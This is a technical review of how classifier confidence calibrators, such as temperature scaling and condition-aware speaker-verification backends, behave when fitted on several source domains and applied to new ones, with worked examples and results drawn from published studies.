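# Confidence calibrators fitted on several domains and used on unseen ones

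## Confidence, temperature and the problem of a new domain

A classifier is a model that picks one answer from a fixed list, such as a diagnosis for a chest X-ray or an option in a multiple-choice question. It usually assigns a probability to every answer on the list, and its confidence is the probability of the answer it picks. People use this confidence to make decisions. In medical imaging, as Penso notes in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2025), low-confidence images go to a physician for review, so a wrong answer with high confidence can go unreviewed.

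A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are correct. Modern neural networks are often miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. The common remedy is a calibrator, a function fitted after training that maps the model's outputs to better calibrated confidence without changing the model. Fitting a calibrator requires labelled data, and how well it works depends on how closely those data match the inputs it is later used on.

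A domain is a distribution that data come from, such as one hospital, one image style or one question-answering task. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes 20 hospitals that share a diagnostic model and a 21st that joins later. The calibrator is fitted on labelled data from the first 20, which are called source domains. The 21st is a new domain because none of its labels are used in the fitting. The simplest approach is to pool the data from all 20 and fit a single temperature. More elaborate calibrators use the differences among the 20, and they are worth the trouble only if they work better at the 21st than that single temperature does.

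### Logits, softmax and temperature

The standard definitions come from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $\hat{P}$ for its confidence and $Y$ for the correct answer. The model is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The probability on the left is taken over a distribution of data, so a model is calibrated only with respect to a particular distribution. The same model can be calibrated in one hospital and overconfident in the next. Calibration is also an average property, and a weak one on its own. A weather forecaster who announces the yearly frequency of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecasts are useless because they don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

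Inside the network, each of the $K$ possible answers first receives a raw score, its logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j/T)}, \qquad \text{confidence} = \max_k \, p_k(T).$$

At $T = 1$ nothing changes. A temperature above 1 shrinks the differences between logits and lowers confidence, which approaches $1/K$ as $T$ grows, while a temperature below 1 raises confidence. Dividing by a positive number and exponentiating both preserve the order of the logits, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

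To choose $T$, one minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on labelled data outside the training set. For $n$ examples with correct answers $y_i$ this is

$$\mathrm{NLL}(T) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(T),$$

a loss that punishes a model heavily for giving the correct answer a tiny probability. Setting its derivative to zero shows what the fit achieves. At the best $T$, the average logit of the correct answer equals the average logit expected under the model's own rescaled probabilities. This is a single equation about a single average over all the data in the fit, and nothing in it requires the balance to hold in any one part of those data.

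### Expected calibration error and what it can hide

Most papers measure miscalibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

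By this measure, temperature scaling works very well on familiar data. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues used a single temperature to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%. More flexible calibrators with thousands of parameters did far worse. They explicitly assumed that validation and test data come from the same distribution.

ECE depends on the number of bins. Suppose half of a model's answers have confidence 0.81 and accuracy 75%, and the other half have confidence 0.85 and accuracy 91%. With 15 equal bins, both halves fall between 0.80 and 0.867, their six-point errors cancel, and ECE is 0. With 30 bins, the halves separate and ECE is six points. But finer bins hold fewer answers, which makes the observed accuracy noisier. If a bin holds 25 answers that each have an 80% chance of being right, its observed accuracy differs from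 80% by about six points on average, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of that size. Splitting a test set by domain makes this worse. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) lists both weaknesses and also reports the Brier score, the mean squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. The Brier score needs no bins, but it also changes with accuracy. Many papers use 15 bins, but Yu and colleagues use 100 on one dataset and 20 on two others, so ECE figures are safest to compare within one paper.

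A more serious problem with several domains is that when they share bins, overconfidence in one domain offsets underconfidence in another. Computing ECE separately in each domain and then averaging over the domains avoids this, and the result is the per-domain ECE.

### Two domains, one temperature

For example, a model might answer questions with two possible answers, with its favoured logit always exceeding the other by 2. Its raw confidence is then $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.88$ on every question, but it is right 88% of the time in domain A and only 62% of the time in domain B. The temperature that makes its confidence equal to an accuracy $a$ is $T = 2/\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$.

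| | Domain A | Domain B | A and B pooled equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 62% | 75% |
| Raw confidence | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Temperature that fits | 1.0 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Confidence at T = 1.8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Error at T = 1.8 | 13 points too low | 13 points too high | 0 |

The pooled fit has an ECE of 0 on the pooled data, but its confidence is off by 13 points in each domain. Without calibration, the errors were 0 in A and 26 points in B, which also average 13. The pooled temperature has therefore moved half of B's error to A without improving the average per-domain ECE. No other single temperature would do better, because any confidence between 0.62 and 0.88 is too low in A and too high in B by amounts that add up to 26 points.

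A calibrator can overcome this limit only with information about the domain. Every question in the example has the same logit margin, so any function of the logits alone returns the same confidence in A and B. But the input itself may still differ, and so may its embedding, the vector of internal features that the model computes for it. If the embedding identified the domain without error, a calibrator could use T = 1.0 in A and 4.1 in B and give correct confidence in both. A feature that indicated the correct domain only 80% of the time would still help. A calibrator fitted by NLL would then give confidence 0.83 where the feature indicated A and 0.67 where it indicated B, and per-domain ECE would fall from 13 points to 8.3.

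This cancellation also happens in real systems. In *Chinese Decision*, Yan and Guo (2026) fitted one temperature to each of several Chinese language models that choose among lettered options, and tested them on 307,900 general, medical, legal and financial decisions. For the smallest model, the temperature of 1.108 cut pooled ECE from 1.07% to 0.28%. But ECE rose from 0.17% to 1.13% on medical decisions and from 1.50% to 3.06% on financial ones, while it fell to 1.69% on general decisions and 4.03% on legal ones. The average ECE over the four domains barely changed, from 2.60% to 2.48%. The model had been overconfident on general questions and about right on medical ones, and lowering its confidence everywhere made the medical and financial answers underconfident. None of these domains was new to the model. Yu and colleagues saw the same pattern on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs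 with artificial damage.

Yan and Guo recommend using a separate temperature for each domain when the domain is known at the time of use. This works for the 20 hospitals used for fitting but doesn't provide a temperature for a new one.

### How calibration fares when the data change

Calibration can survive a change in the inputs. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) studies covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each answer for a given input does not. It proves that calibration carries over exactly when the inputs that receive a given score have, on average, the same true chance of each answer in both domains. In the paper's illustration, the inputs are numbers centred on −0.5 in one domain and on 0.5 in the other, but the model's score and the true chance depend only on the distance from zero, so the calibration error stays the same.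 The condition fails in the example of A and B, where the same score goes with 88% accuracy in one domain and 62% in the other.

Measurements suggest that a temperature fitted on one domain often fails on another. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to find two lung conditions in CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays from Stanford, fitted temperatures there, and applied them to MIMIC-CXR, X-rays from another hospital system. Over the four combinations of network and condition, ECE went from 0.022 to 0.028, from 0.100 to 0.105 and from 0.049 to 0.046, and stayed at 0.181 in the last. They put more weight on the fact that confidence on wrong answers rose in all four cases. But all their temperatures were below 1, which raises confidence on every answer, so that rise would have appeared at any hospital. The evidence of poor transfer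 is that ECE barely changed, and part of the failure may come from fitting on only 202 images.

Satellite images give a starker example. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures on 400 clean images per dataset for classifiers built on 16 different networks, then added synthetic cloud to the test images. At medium severity, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. For the networks trained on satellite or aerial images, ECE was 0.400 without calibration and 0.403 with it. The clean images had shown almost no miscalibration, so fitting on them gave no information about the effect of cloud. The strongest reason to fit on several domains is that the model may already be failing on some of them.

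The damage tends to grow with the size of the shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that calibrators fitted on ordinary images still help under mild corruption, help less as it worsens, and can be worse than no calibration when it is severe. The evidence from language models is mixed. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), a calibration curve fitted on any one of three datasets improved results on the other two. It occasionally beat a curve fitted on the test dataset's own domain, where miscalibration was too slight to learn from. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a calibrator built on token probabilities (those the model gives to each piece of text it writes). It had a low ECE on familiar data but did worse than the raw probabilities when moved between sets of maths problems.

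Calibrators can gain some protection against shift without any extra domains. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 image models on eight tasks with real changes of scanner, place or population. They found that adding a few unrelated texture images to the fitting data made temperature scaling one of the most reliable calibrators under shift for single models, though it worsened calibration on familiar data in several tasks. So even if a multi-domain method beats a pooled temperature, a simpler method that needs no extra domains may be competitive with it.

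### What a calibrator may receive from the new domain

Methods differ in what they require from the new domain, and a fair comparison has to hold that fixed.

In the strictest setting, the calibrator is fixed before the new domain appears, as it would be for the 21st hospital on its first morning. For each prediction, it can use only that test input's logits, embedding or text.

A second group of methods uses a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new domain. The batch shows how these inputs differ from the source inputs, but not how often the model is right about them. One approach gives more weight to source examples that resemble the new inputs, but Dong and colleagues point out that the weights become unstable when the new inputs are rare among the sources. Penso instead estimates accuracy in the new domain from accuracy in the source domain and the measured difference between the two,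 then adjusts confidence to match. He reports that existing methods of this group often fail when the difference is large. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) sets one model's temperature so that its predictions on the batch align with those of a second model, so any overconfidence in the second model carries over to the first. In the example of A and B, a batch from B would not help a method that used only the logits, because B's logits look exactly like A's.

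A small labelled sample from B gives a direct estimate of its accuracy. With a hundred labelled answers, the standard error would be about five points, much smaller than the 13-point error of the pooled temperature. Labels do not always solve the problem, however. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) compares four strategies for the related task of setting a threshold below which a model declines to answer: using source data alone, reweighted source data, target labels alone, or source and target data combined. In transfer between two sets of open trivia questions, all four strategies led the system to decline every question, whatever the number of labels tried.

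### Reference points and the share of the gap closed

An ECE of 5% in a new domain is hard to judge on its own, so it helps to compare it with three baselines. The first is uncalibrated confidence (T = 1), which shows whether calibration helped. The second is the pooled temperature, which is fitted on all source domains together and used everywhere. A multi-domain method has to beat this baseline, which papers label TS, TS-CV or set-level calibration. The third is the target-fitted temperature, which is fitted on labelled data from the new domain. It can't be used on a truly new domain, but it shows how well temperature scaling could do there.

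The last two give a scale for the gain:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{method}}}{\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{target-fitted}}}.$$

In the example of A and B, the feature that was right 80% of the time brought per-domain ECE from 13 points to 8.3, where temperatures fitted to each domain would reach 0. That closes 36% of the gap. A feature that was right 90% of the time would close 64%, so the gain rises steeply with how well the input reveals the domain. (Real domains are messier, and the formula does not depend on any of this.)

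The shares for real methods are computed here from the papers' published tables, which is possible only where a table gives all three ECE values. The share is negative when a method does worse than the pooled temperature. It can exceed 100% because a method that varies the temperature from input to input may beat the best single temperature. It is also erratic when the gap is small. With a pooled ECE of 3.0% and a target-fitted ECE of 2.8%, for example, a method at 2.6% closes 200% of a negligible gap. The share should therefore be reported with the ECE values.

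### Inside and outside the range of the source domains

How much one can hope for depends on where the new domain lies. Interpolation means that it lies among the source domains, extrapolation that it lies outside them. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, caution that the words have no single agreed meaning, and adopt a strict one. For source distributions $p^1, \dots, p^E$, an interpolation is any mixture

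$$p^{\lambda} = \sum_{e=1}^{E} \lambda_e \, p^e, \qquad \lambda_e \ge 0, \quad \sum_{e=1}^{E} \lambda_e = 1.$$

Extrapolation lets some weights drop a little below zero.

Under the strict definition, calibration in every source domain is enough for interpolation. If 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 are correct in each source domain, then 80% of them are correct in any mixture of those domains, because the average of equal numbers is that number. Calibration on the pooled data ensures calibration only for the mixture in the fitting data. For example, the temperature of 1.8 is right only for equal parts of A and B.

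Neither assurance holds outside the mixtures. Suppose the model has the same logit margin of 2 in a new domain C but is right 55% of the time. C needs a temperature of about 10, far from those of A and B, and the pooled temperature gives a confidence that is off by 20 points. A calibrator that learned to tell A from B might extrapolate the trend to C, or might treat C like A.

A looser picture places domains along a scale. In a simulation in *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026), nine source domains sit at evenly spaced points from −5 to 5. One new domain sits at 2, which requires interpolation, and another at 6, which requires extrapolation. The method there reached 73% accuracy at 2 and 86% at 6. Accuracy does not directly measure calibration, but the result suggests that position alone is not a reliable guide to difficulty. Position is also hard to establish for real data. *Learning in High Dimension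 Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) argues that when inputs or embeddings have many dimensions, a new sample almost always lies outside the region spanned by the old ones, even if the source has not changed. Nearly every new image would then count as extrapolation, so the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is more useful for whole domains, such as a sixth level of blur after five known ones.

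Roschewitz and colleagues object to multi-domain calibrators mainly because these methods need several labelled domains that reliably capture future shifts. They call this "a highly impractical assumption". They did not test a multi-domain calibrator, so they support the objection by argument rather than measurement.

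## Speaker verification scores adjusted to recording conditions

Speaker verification means deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. Banks can use it to check a caller's identity, and forensic experts use it to compare a suspect's voice with a questioned recording. Each comparison, called a trial, pairs an enrollment recording from the known speaker with a test recording from the unknown one. Trials differ in microphone, noise, language and recording length, and each combination of these conditions acts as a domain. Speech researchers were already adapting their models to such conditions in 2005, long before temperature scaling became common for neural networks.

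### From a score to a likelihood ratio

A neural network turns each recording into an embedding, and a scoring model compares the two embeddings. The usual scoring model is probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), which describes how embeddings vary between speakers and between recordings of one speaker. Its score should be a log-likelihood ratio (LLR):

$$\mathrm{LLR} = \log \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{same speaker})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{different speakers})}.$$

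A log-likelihood ratio (LLR) of log 2 means that the data are twice as likely if the same person speaks in both recordings than if different people do. The LLR does not include the prior probability of a match, which differs between applications. Adding the log prior odds and applying the sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, gives the probability of a match. Ferrer, McLaren and Brümmer (2021), in *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions*, point out that a correct LLR also determines the decision threshold. If 1% of trials are matches and both kinds of error are equally bad, the system should accept when the LLR exceeds log 99, or about 4.6, whatever the recording conditions.

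In practice PLDA's assumptions don't hold exactly, so its raw score $s$ needs a calibrator. The usual one has a scale $\alpha$ and a shift $\beta$:

$$l = \alpha s + \beta.$$

Logistic regression chooses the two numbers by minimising a weighted cross-entropy over $N_s$ same-speaker and $N_d$ different-speaker trials:

$$C_\pi = -\frac{\pi}{N_s}\sum_{\text{same}} \log q_i \;-\; \frac{1-\pi}{N_d}\sum_{\text{different}} \log(1-q_i), \qquad q_i = \sigma\!\left(l_i + \log\tfrac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right),$$

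where $\pi$ is the assumed share of matches. Temperature scaling with two classes is the special case $\alpha = 1/T$ and $\beta = 0$. A global calibrator uses one scale and one shift for every trial. When it learns from all source domains together, it is the counterpart of the pooled temperature.

A simple model shows why the right scale and shift depend on the recordings. Suppose that same-speaker scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_s$, and different-speaker scores one with mean $\mu_d$ and the same variance $v$. The correct calibrator is then

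$$\alpha = \frac{\mu_s - \mu_d}{v}, \qquad \beta = -\alpha\,\frac{\mu_s + \mu_d}{2}.$$

Suppose that with clean recordings the mean score is 4 for same-speaker pairs and −4 for different-speaker pairs, and the variance is 8, so that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. If noise makes two recordings of one person less alike and the same-speaker mean drops to 0, the correct values become $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$. A raw score of −2 is then evidence against a match in the clean case (LLR −2) but not evidence for or against one in the noisy case (LLR 0).

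Real scores can behave much like this. In *Entropy-aware logistic regression for fusion of large-scale speaker recognition systems*, Bousquet and Rouvier (2026) sorted trials by a reliability measure based on the network's own uncertainty. The equal error rate, measured at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal, was 6.35% in the least reliable tenth and 1.27% in the most reliable. Low reliability distorted the same-speaker scores but left the variation between speakers roughly unchanged. A short recording usually needs a smaller scale because it carries less evidence. Ferrer and her co-authors also cite earlier measurements in which microphone distance and a change of language badly damaged calibration.

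### Actual and minimum Cllr

Speaker verification researchers rarely use ECE. Their standard measure is Cllr, the cost of the log-likelihood ratio (LLR), which is the cross-entropy above with $\pi = 0.5$, divided by log 2. A system that always gives an LLR of 0 has a Cllr of 1, so a system with a Cllr above 1 does worse than one that ignores the recordings.

Cllr rises both when a system separates speakers poorly and when its LLRs are miscalibrated. To tell the two apart, researchers also compute the minimum Cllr, which is the Cllr of the same scores after the best recalibration on the test set's own labels. The difference between actual and minimum Cllr shows how much miscalibration adds. In the example, the clean calibrator has a Cllr of 0.28 on clean recordings. On noisy ones, its actual Cllr is 1.10 and the minimum is 0.71. The noisy scores still contain useful evidence, but the wrong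 scale and shift make the resulting LLRs worse than always reporting an LLR of 0, which gives a Cllr of 1.

### Calibrators that use known metadata

The oldest remedy is to give the calibrator a description of the recordings. One early method grouped trials by duration, channel and the speaker's gender, and fitted a separate model to each group. Mandasari, Saeidi and colleagues (2013), in *Quality Measure Functions for Calibration of Speaker Recognition Systems*, instead put duration into the calibration formula itself. Their approach is still in use. *Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a challenge entry with the calibrator

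$$l = w_0 s + w_1 \log d_e + w_2 \log d_t + w_3 \lVert e \rVert + w_4 \lVert t \rVert + w_5\,\mathrm{SNR}_e + w_6\,\mathrm{SNR}_t + b,$$

where $d_e$ and $d_t$ are the durations of the two recordings, $\lVert e \rVert$ and $\lVert t \rVert$ the lengths of their embedding vectors, and SNR the signal-to-noise ratio.

In this formula the conditions change only the shift, not the scale $w_0$, so it could not produce the change in scale from 1 to 0.5 in the noisy example. Separate calibrators for each group can change both the shift and the scale, but a trial that fits none of the groups has no calibrator. Both approaches also require someone to know in advance which properties matter.

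### A calibrator for every trial

Trial-based calibration postpones the fitting until the trial arrives. McLaren, Lawson and colleagues (2014), in *Trial-Based Calibration for Speaker Recognition in Unseen Conditions*, took the idea from forensic experts, who look for comparison recordings that resemble the case at hand. In 2019, Ferrer, Nandwana and colleagues, in *Toward Fail-Safe Speaker Recognition*, published an improved version, which works as follows:

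1. A second PLDA model, trained on condition labels instead of speaker labels, estimates how likely two recordings are to share the same gender, language, channel and noise. It compares the trial's enrollment recording with every enrollment recording in the calibration data, and does the same for the test recording.
2. The method keeps the most similar recordings on each side and pairs them all up, taking enough of them to obtain about 100 same-speaker trials.
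3. Logistic regression fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to these pairs. A penalty keeps them near the global values $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$:

$$L(\alpha,\beta) + \lambda L(\alpha_0,\beta_0)\left[\frac{(\alpha-\alpha_0)^2}{\alpha_0^2} + \frac{(\beta-\beta_0)^2}{\beta_0^2}\right],$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy and $\lambda = 0.05$. Clustering of image features, a later relative of this method, forms its groups in advance.

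Trial-based calibration worked well when the calibration data included the right conditions. On seven development sets, the global calibrator's Cllr was on average 32% above that of a calibrator fitted to matching data, and trial-based calibration cut this excess to 2% or less. The researchers then gave each test set only calibration data that had worked poorly for it. With no suitable data to select, trial-based calibration had an excess of 88%, compared with 85% for the global calibrator.

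A less extreme test used ten conditions from a collection the FBI assembled for calibration research. The calibration data came from other collections, included 144 speakers, and was 96% telephone speech. Both methods used only calibration recordings of matching duration. In the table, the calibrator fitted to matching data takes the place of a target-fitted temperature, and the share of the gap closed is calculated from Cllr instead of ECE.

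| FBI recordings | Global | Trial-based | Fitted to matching data | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellphone, English against another language | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 64% |
| Microphone and telephone, English | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 36% |
| Studio microphone, Arabic | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 43% |
| Average of all ten conditions | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 48% |

Trial-based calibration closed half the gap, a substantial gain over a single global calibrator. But it still left the Arabic studio recordings, the easiest of the ten for telling speakers apart, with a Cllr of 0.52 when 0.02 was possible.

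The 2019 version could also reject a trial, giving no LLR if fewer than 20 same-speaker calibration trials were similar enough. The researchers considered falling back on the global calibrator or an LLR of 0, but either could be far from the correct value, and a large error in court could seriously harm a defendant. On the development sets, the system rejected 16% of trials when matching data were available and 82% when they were not. It made its worst mistakes on very clean speech. Without matching data, it rejected only 13% of trials from a set of Australian interviews, although their Cllr was more than twice what matching data would have given. It also rejected only 17% of the Arabic studio trials. The researchers suspected that their similarity model had learned mainly from degraded recordings.

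### Side information learned with the rest of the model

Trial-based calibration is also slow. One test set took about 3,000 minutes on a single processor, against less than 10 seconds with a global calibrator. Ferrer and McLaren (2019), in *A Discriminative Condition-Aware Backend for Speaker Verification*, replaced the search with a formula. They summarise the conditions of each recording in a short side-information vector, $z_1$ for one recording and $z_2$ for the other, and compute the scale from the two vectors:

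$$\alpha = 2 z_1^{\top}\Lambda_\alpha z_2 + z_1^{\top}\Gamma_\alpha z_1 + z_2^{\top}\Gamma_\alpha z_2 + (z_1+z_2)^{\top}c_\alpha + k_\alpha.$$

The shift $\beta$ has the same form with its own parameters. The term with $\Lambda_\alpha$ captures how the two sets of conditions combine, such as when a telephone recording is compared with a studio one. Training starts with the constants $k_\alpha$ and $k_\beta$ at the global calibrator's values and every other parameter at zero, so the model begins as a global calibrator and departs from it only where this lowers the cross-entropy. The same training also adjusts the scoring model.

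In the 2019 version, the side information came from a separate network trained to recognise labelled conditions. The version by Ferrer and McLaren (2020), in *A Speaker Verification Backend for Improved Calibration Performance across Varying Conditions*, computes it from the speaker embedding $x_i$ and needs no condition labels:

$$m_i = \mathrm{Norm}(A_m x_i + b_m), \qquad z_i = \log \mathrm{softmax}(W m_i),$$

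where Norm rescales a vector to length 1. The matrix $A_m$ starts from the directions in the embedding that are least useful for telling speakers apart, since these are likely to reflect the recording conditions.

The training data covered five domains: interviews from online video (53%), two groups of mainly telephone collections (25% and 11%), telephone calls in five languages other than English (6%) and very clean interviews in Australian English (4%). A second stage of training gave the five domains similar weight so that the largest would not dominate the calibration. The researchers used development portions of three of the test collections for tuning. The other two, a bilingual set in Arabic, Korean, Spanish and English and a set of Chinese interviews, had no development portion.

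Both versions were well calibrated on every test set except the Chinese interviews, and the 2020 version outperformed trial-based calibration. It is not fully clear from these two papers whether the method beats one calibrator fitted on all source data. Their charts show three global calibrators, each fitted on a different source set, and none was best on every test set. Ferrer and McLaren write that merging the three sets gave a compromise that depended heavily on the proportions of each set, but they don't show those results.

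### The Chinese interviews

The test set on which the method failed, FVCCMN, has 68 female speakers of Chinese recorded with high-quality lapel microphones. The only very clean speech in the training data was in Australian English. About 1% of the training data was in Chinese, all of it recorded over the telephone, so the model was never trained on clean Chinese speech.

A global calibrator fitted only on the Australian interviews worked reasonably well on the Chinese ones, so the training data already included useful calibration data. Ferrer and McLaren think their model treated the Australian data as irrelevant because the language was different. Trial-based calibration also failed on the Chinese set, probably for the same reason. When Ferrer and McLaren plotted the side-information vectors, the centre of the Chinese set lay outside the main mass of the training data, so the formula was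 extrapolating to a region where training had not tested its scale and shift.

Both papers conclude that a system should reject such trials as too unlike the training data. Judging by the plot, the side information could help detect them, but neither paper tests a rule for doing so. Caution is warranted because trial-based rejection, too, let through very clean speech that it calibrated badly. Rejection would also have discarded trials that a simpler calibrator could handle.

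### A fairer comparison in 2021

The 2021 backend by Ferrer, McLaren and Brümmer adds a stage that sets a first scale and shift from the durations of the two recordings. The side information then sets a second pair:

$$l = \alpha_{\text{side}}\,(\alpha_{\text{dur}}\, s + \beta_{\text{dur}}) + \beta_{\text{side}}.$$

This time the global calibrator learned from the same six training domains, with equal weight for each, so it is a proper pooled baseline. The new backend had a lower Cllr on all eight evaluation sets, by up to 85%, and its Cllr was always below 1, unlike the global calibrator's. On most of the FBI conditions, the largest part of the gain came from the duration stage, which adds only 20 parameters.

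However, the gain depended on retraining the scoring model. When Ferrer and colleagues froze PLDA and trained only the condition-dependent calibrator, it did not consistently beat the global one. Most calibrators for image and language models leave the model unchanged, so the 85% does not show what they can achieve.

The new backend also needed labelled data from outside its training domains to choose the final model. Cllr on unfamiliar conditions fluctuated widely between small training steps while minimum Cllr hardly changed, so the instability was almost entirely in the scale and shift of the scores. Choosing the model by its results on familiar conditions led to extremely poor calibration on unfamiliar ones. The researchers therefore trained with 20 random seeds and chose the model that did best on average over held-out speakers from the training domains and two extra collections. One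 of these collections was FVCCMN, so later results on it can't show that the earlier failure was solved. Adding the two collections to the training data, instead of using them to choose the model, made results on the evaluation sets worse.

### Work from 2026

Recent work has concentrated on combining several recognition systems. In *AMECxSV*, Wei, He and colleagues (2026) give a small network the scores of six systems, the durations of the two recordings, and whether they are in the same language. Adding duration or language information lowered Cllr from 0.09 to 0.07 when the network used all six scores, but with a single score Cllr stayed at 0.14, the same as with global calibration. Shuffling the information between trials removed the gain, so the network was using the actual conditions. When the language information came from a language recogniser, which was right about whether the languages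 matched in 78% of trials, the result was no better than with duration alone. The test speakers were new but came from the same dataset as the training speakers.

Bousquet and Rouvier combine speaker verification systems without labels for the recording conditions. They rank each system's reliability on each trial from 1 to 10, give more weight to the systems more reliable on that trial, and average the result with that of a fixed-weight fusion. On 2,000 new speakers from the corpora used in training and development, this improved Cllr for nearly every combination of systems they tried.

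Harder domain shifts remain a problem. *U3-xi* (2026) describes a speaker recogniser that estimates the uncertainty of each embedding and can use that uncertainty in scoring. With a calibrator based on recording quality, the method improved most results on familiar kinds of data, but its gains were unstable on CN-Celeb, a Chinese dataset from outside the training domain.

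## Temperatures for clusters of images: Office-Home and DomainNet

Trial-based calibration searches for matching calibration data for each new pair of recordings. In *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021) apply a similar idea to image classifiers but group the calibration data in advance. They sort labelled source images into clusters with similar embeddings, fit one temperature to each cluster, and give a new image the temperature of the cluster it most resembles. They also try a regression that predicts a temperature from an image's embedding. Neither approach needs data from the new domain or a record of which source domain each image came from.

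### Why several source domains might help

The theoretical argument assumes covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the distributions of inputs in the source data and the new domain, and let $\ell(x)$ be the calibrated model's expected loss on input $x$. Under covariate shift $\ell(x)$ is the same function in both domains, so the average loss changes only because some inputs become more common and others rarer. The density ratio $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$ measures this change, and equals 3 for an input three times as common in the new domain as in the source data.

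The bound on the change in loss takes five steps.

1. Weighting each source input by $w$ turns an average over the source into an average over the new domain. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, had already used this identity for calibration:
$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_p[w\,\ell].$$
It holds only if every input that can occur in the new domain can also occur in the source data.

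2. Subtracting the source loss from both sides gives
$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_p[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_p[(w-1)\,\ell].$$

3. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product:
$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_q[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_p[\ell]\bigr| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[(w-1)^2]\;\mathbb{E}_p[\ell^2]}.$$

4. The average of $w$ over the source data is 1, because $q$ adds up to 1. The first factor is therefore the variance of the density ratio, $\mathrm{Var}_p(w)$.

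5. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so
$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_q[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_p[\ell]\bigr| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathrm{Var}_p(w) + \mathbb{E}_p[\ell^2]\bigr).$$

Fitting a calibrator can reduce the second term but doesn't affect the variance, which depends only on the domains and grows very fast with the distance between them. If the inputs are single numbers that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in both domains, and the means differ by $d$, the variance is $e^{d^2}-1$. This is about 1.7 for $d=1$, 54 for $d=2$ and 8,100 for $d=3$.

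Using more source domains can reduce the variance of the density ratio. Suppose that every image is either a photograph or a drawing, and that photographs make up 90% of the images in source domain 1 and 10% in source domain 2. The table gives the variance for two possible new domains.

| New domain | Source 1 alone | Source 2 alone | Both pooled equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% photographs | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0 |
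| 90% photographs | 0 | 7.11 | 0.64 |

An equal pool never has a higher variance than the average of its members, so pooling protects against an unlucky choice of source. But the pool can be worse than the best single source, as it is for the new domain with 90% photographs. A calibrator that used only the source data most like the new images would do better there, which is the reason for fitting temperatures to clusters.

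The bound motivates the method but does not guarantee much. It guarantees nothing when the new domain contains images unlike any in the source data, because the density ratio is then infinite or undefined. The last step also makes the bound much looser. With a variance of 4 and a mean squared loss of 0.01, step 3 limits the change in loss to 0.2, while step 5 limits it only to 2.0. Finally, the bound concerns loss, and a loss such as NLL rises when images become harder, even if the model's confidence falls to match.

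A large variance of the density ratio also does not have to mean miscalibration. The variance is 1.7 in the example from Dong and colleagues in which the calibration error stays the same.

### The four calibrators

Write $\phi(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$ and $T_0$ for the pooled temperature, the simplest of the four.

The nearest-cluster method works as follows:

1. Compute the embedding of every labelled source image.
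2. Run k-means, which places $K$ centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$ among the embeddings. It assigns each image to the closest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its images, and repeats until the assignments settle.
3. For each cluster $k$, fit a temperature $T_k$ by minimising NLL on the images in that cluster.
4. For a new image, find the closest centre and divide the logits by that cluster's temperature:
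$$k^*(x) = \arg\min_k \lVert \phi(x) - \mu_k \rVert, \qquad T_{\text{near}}(x) = T_{k^*(x)}.$$

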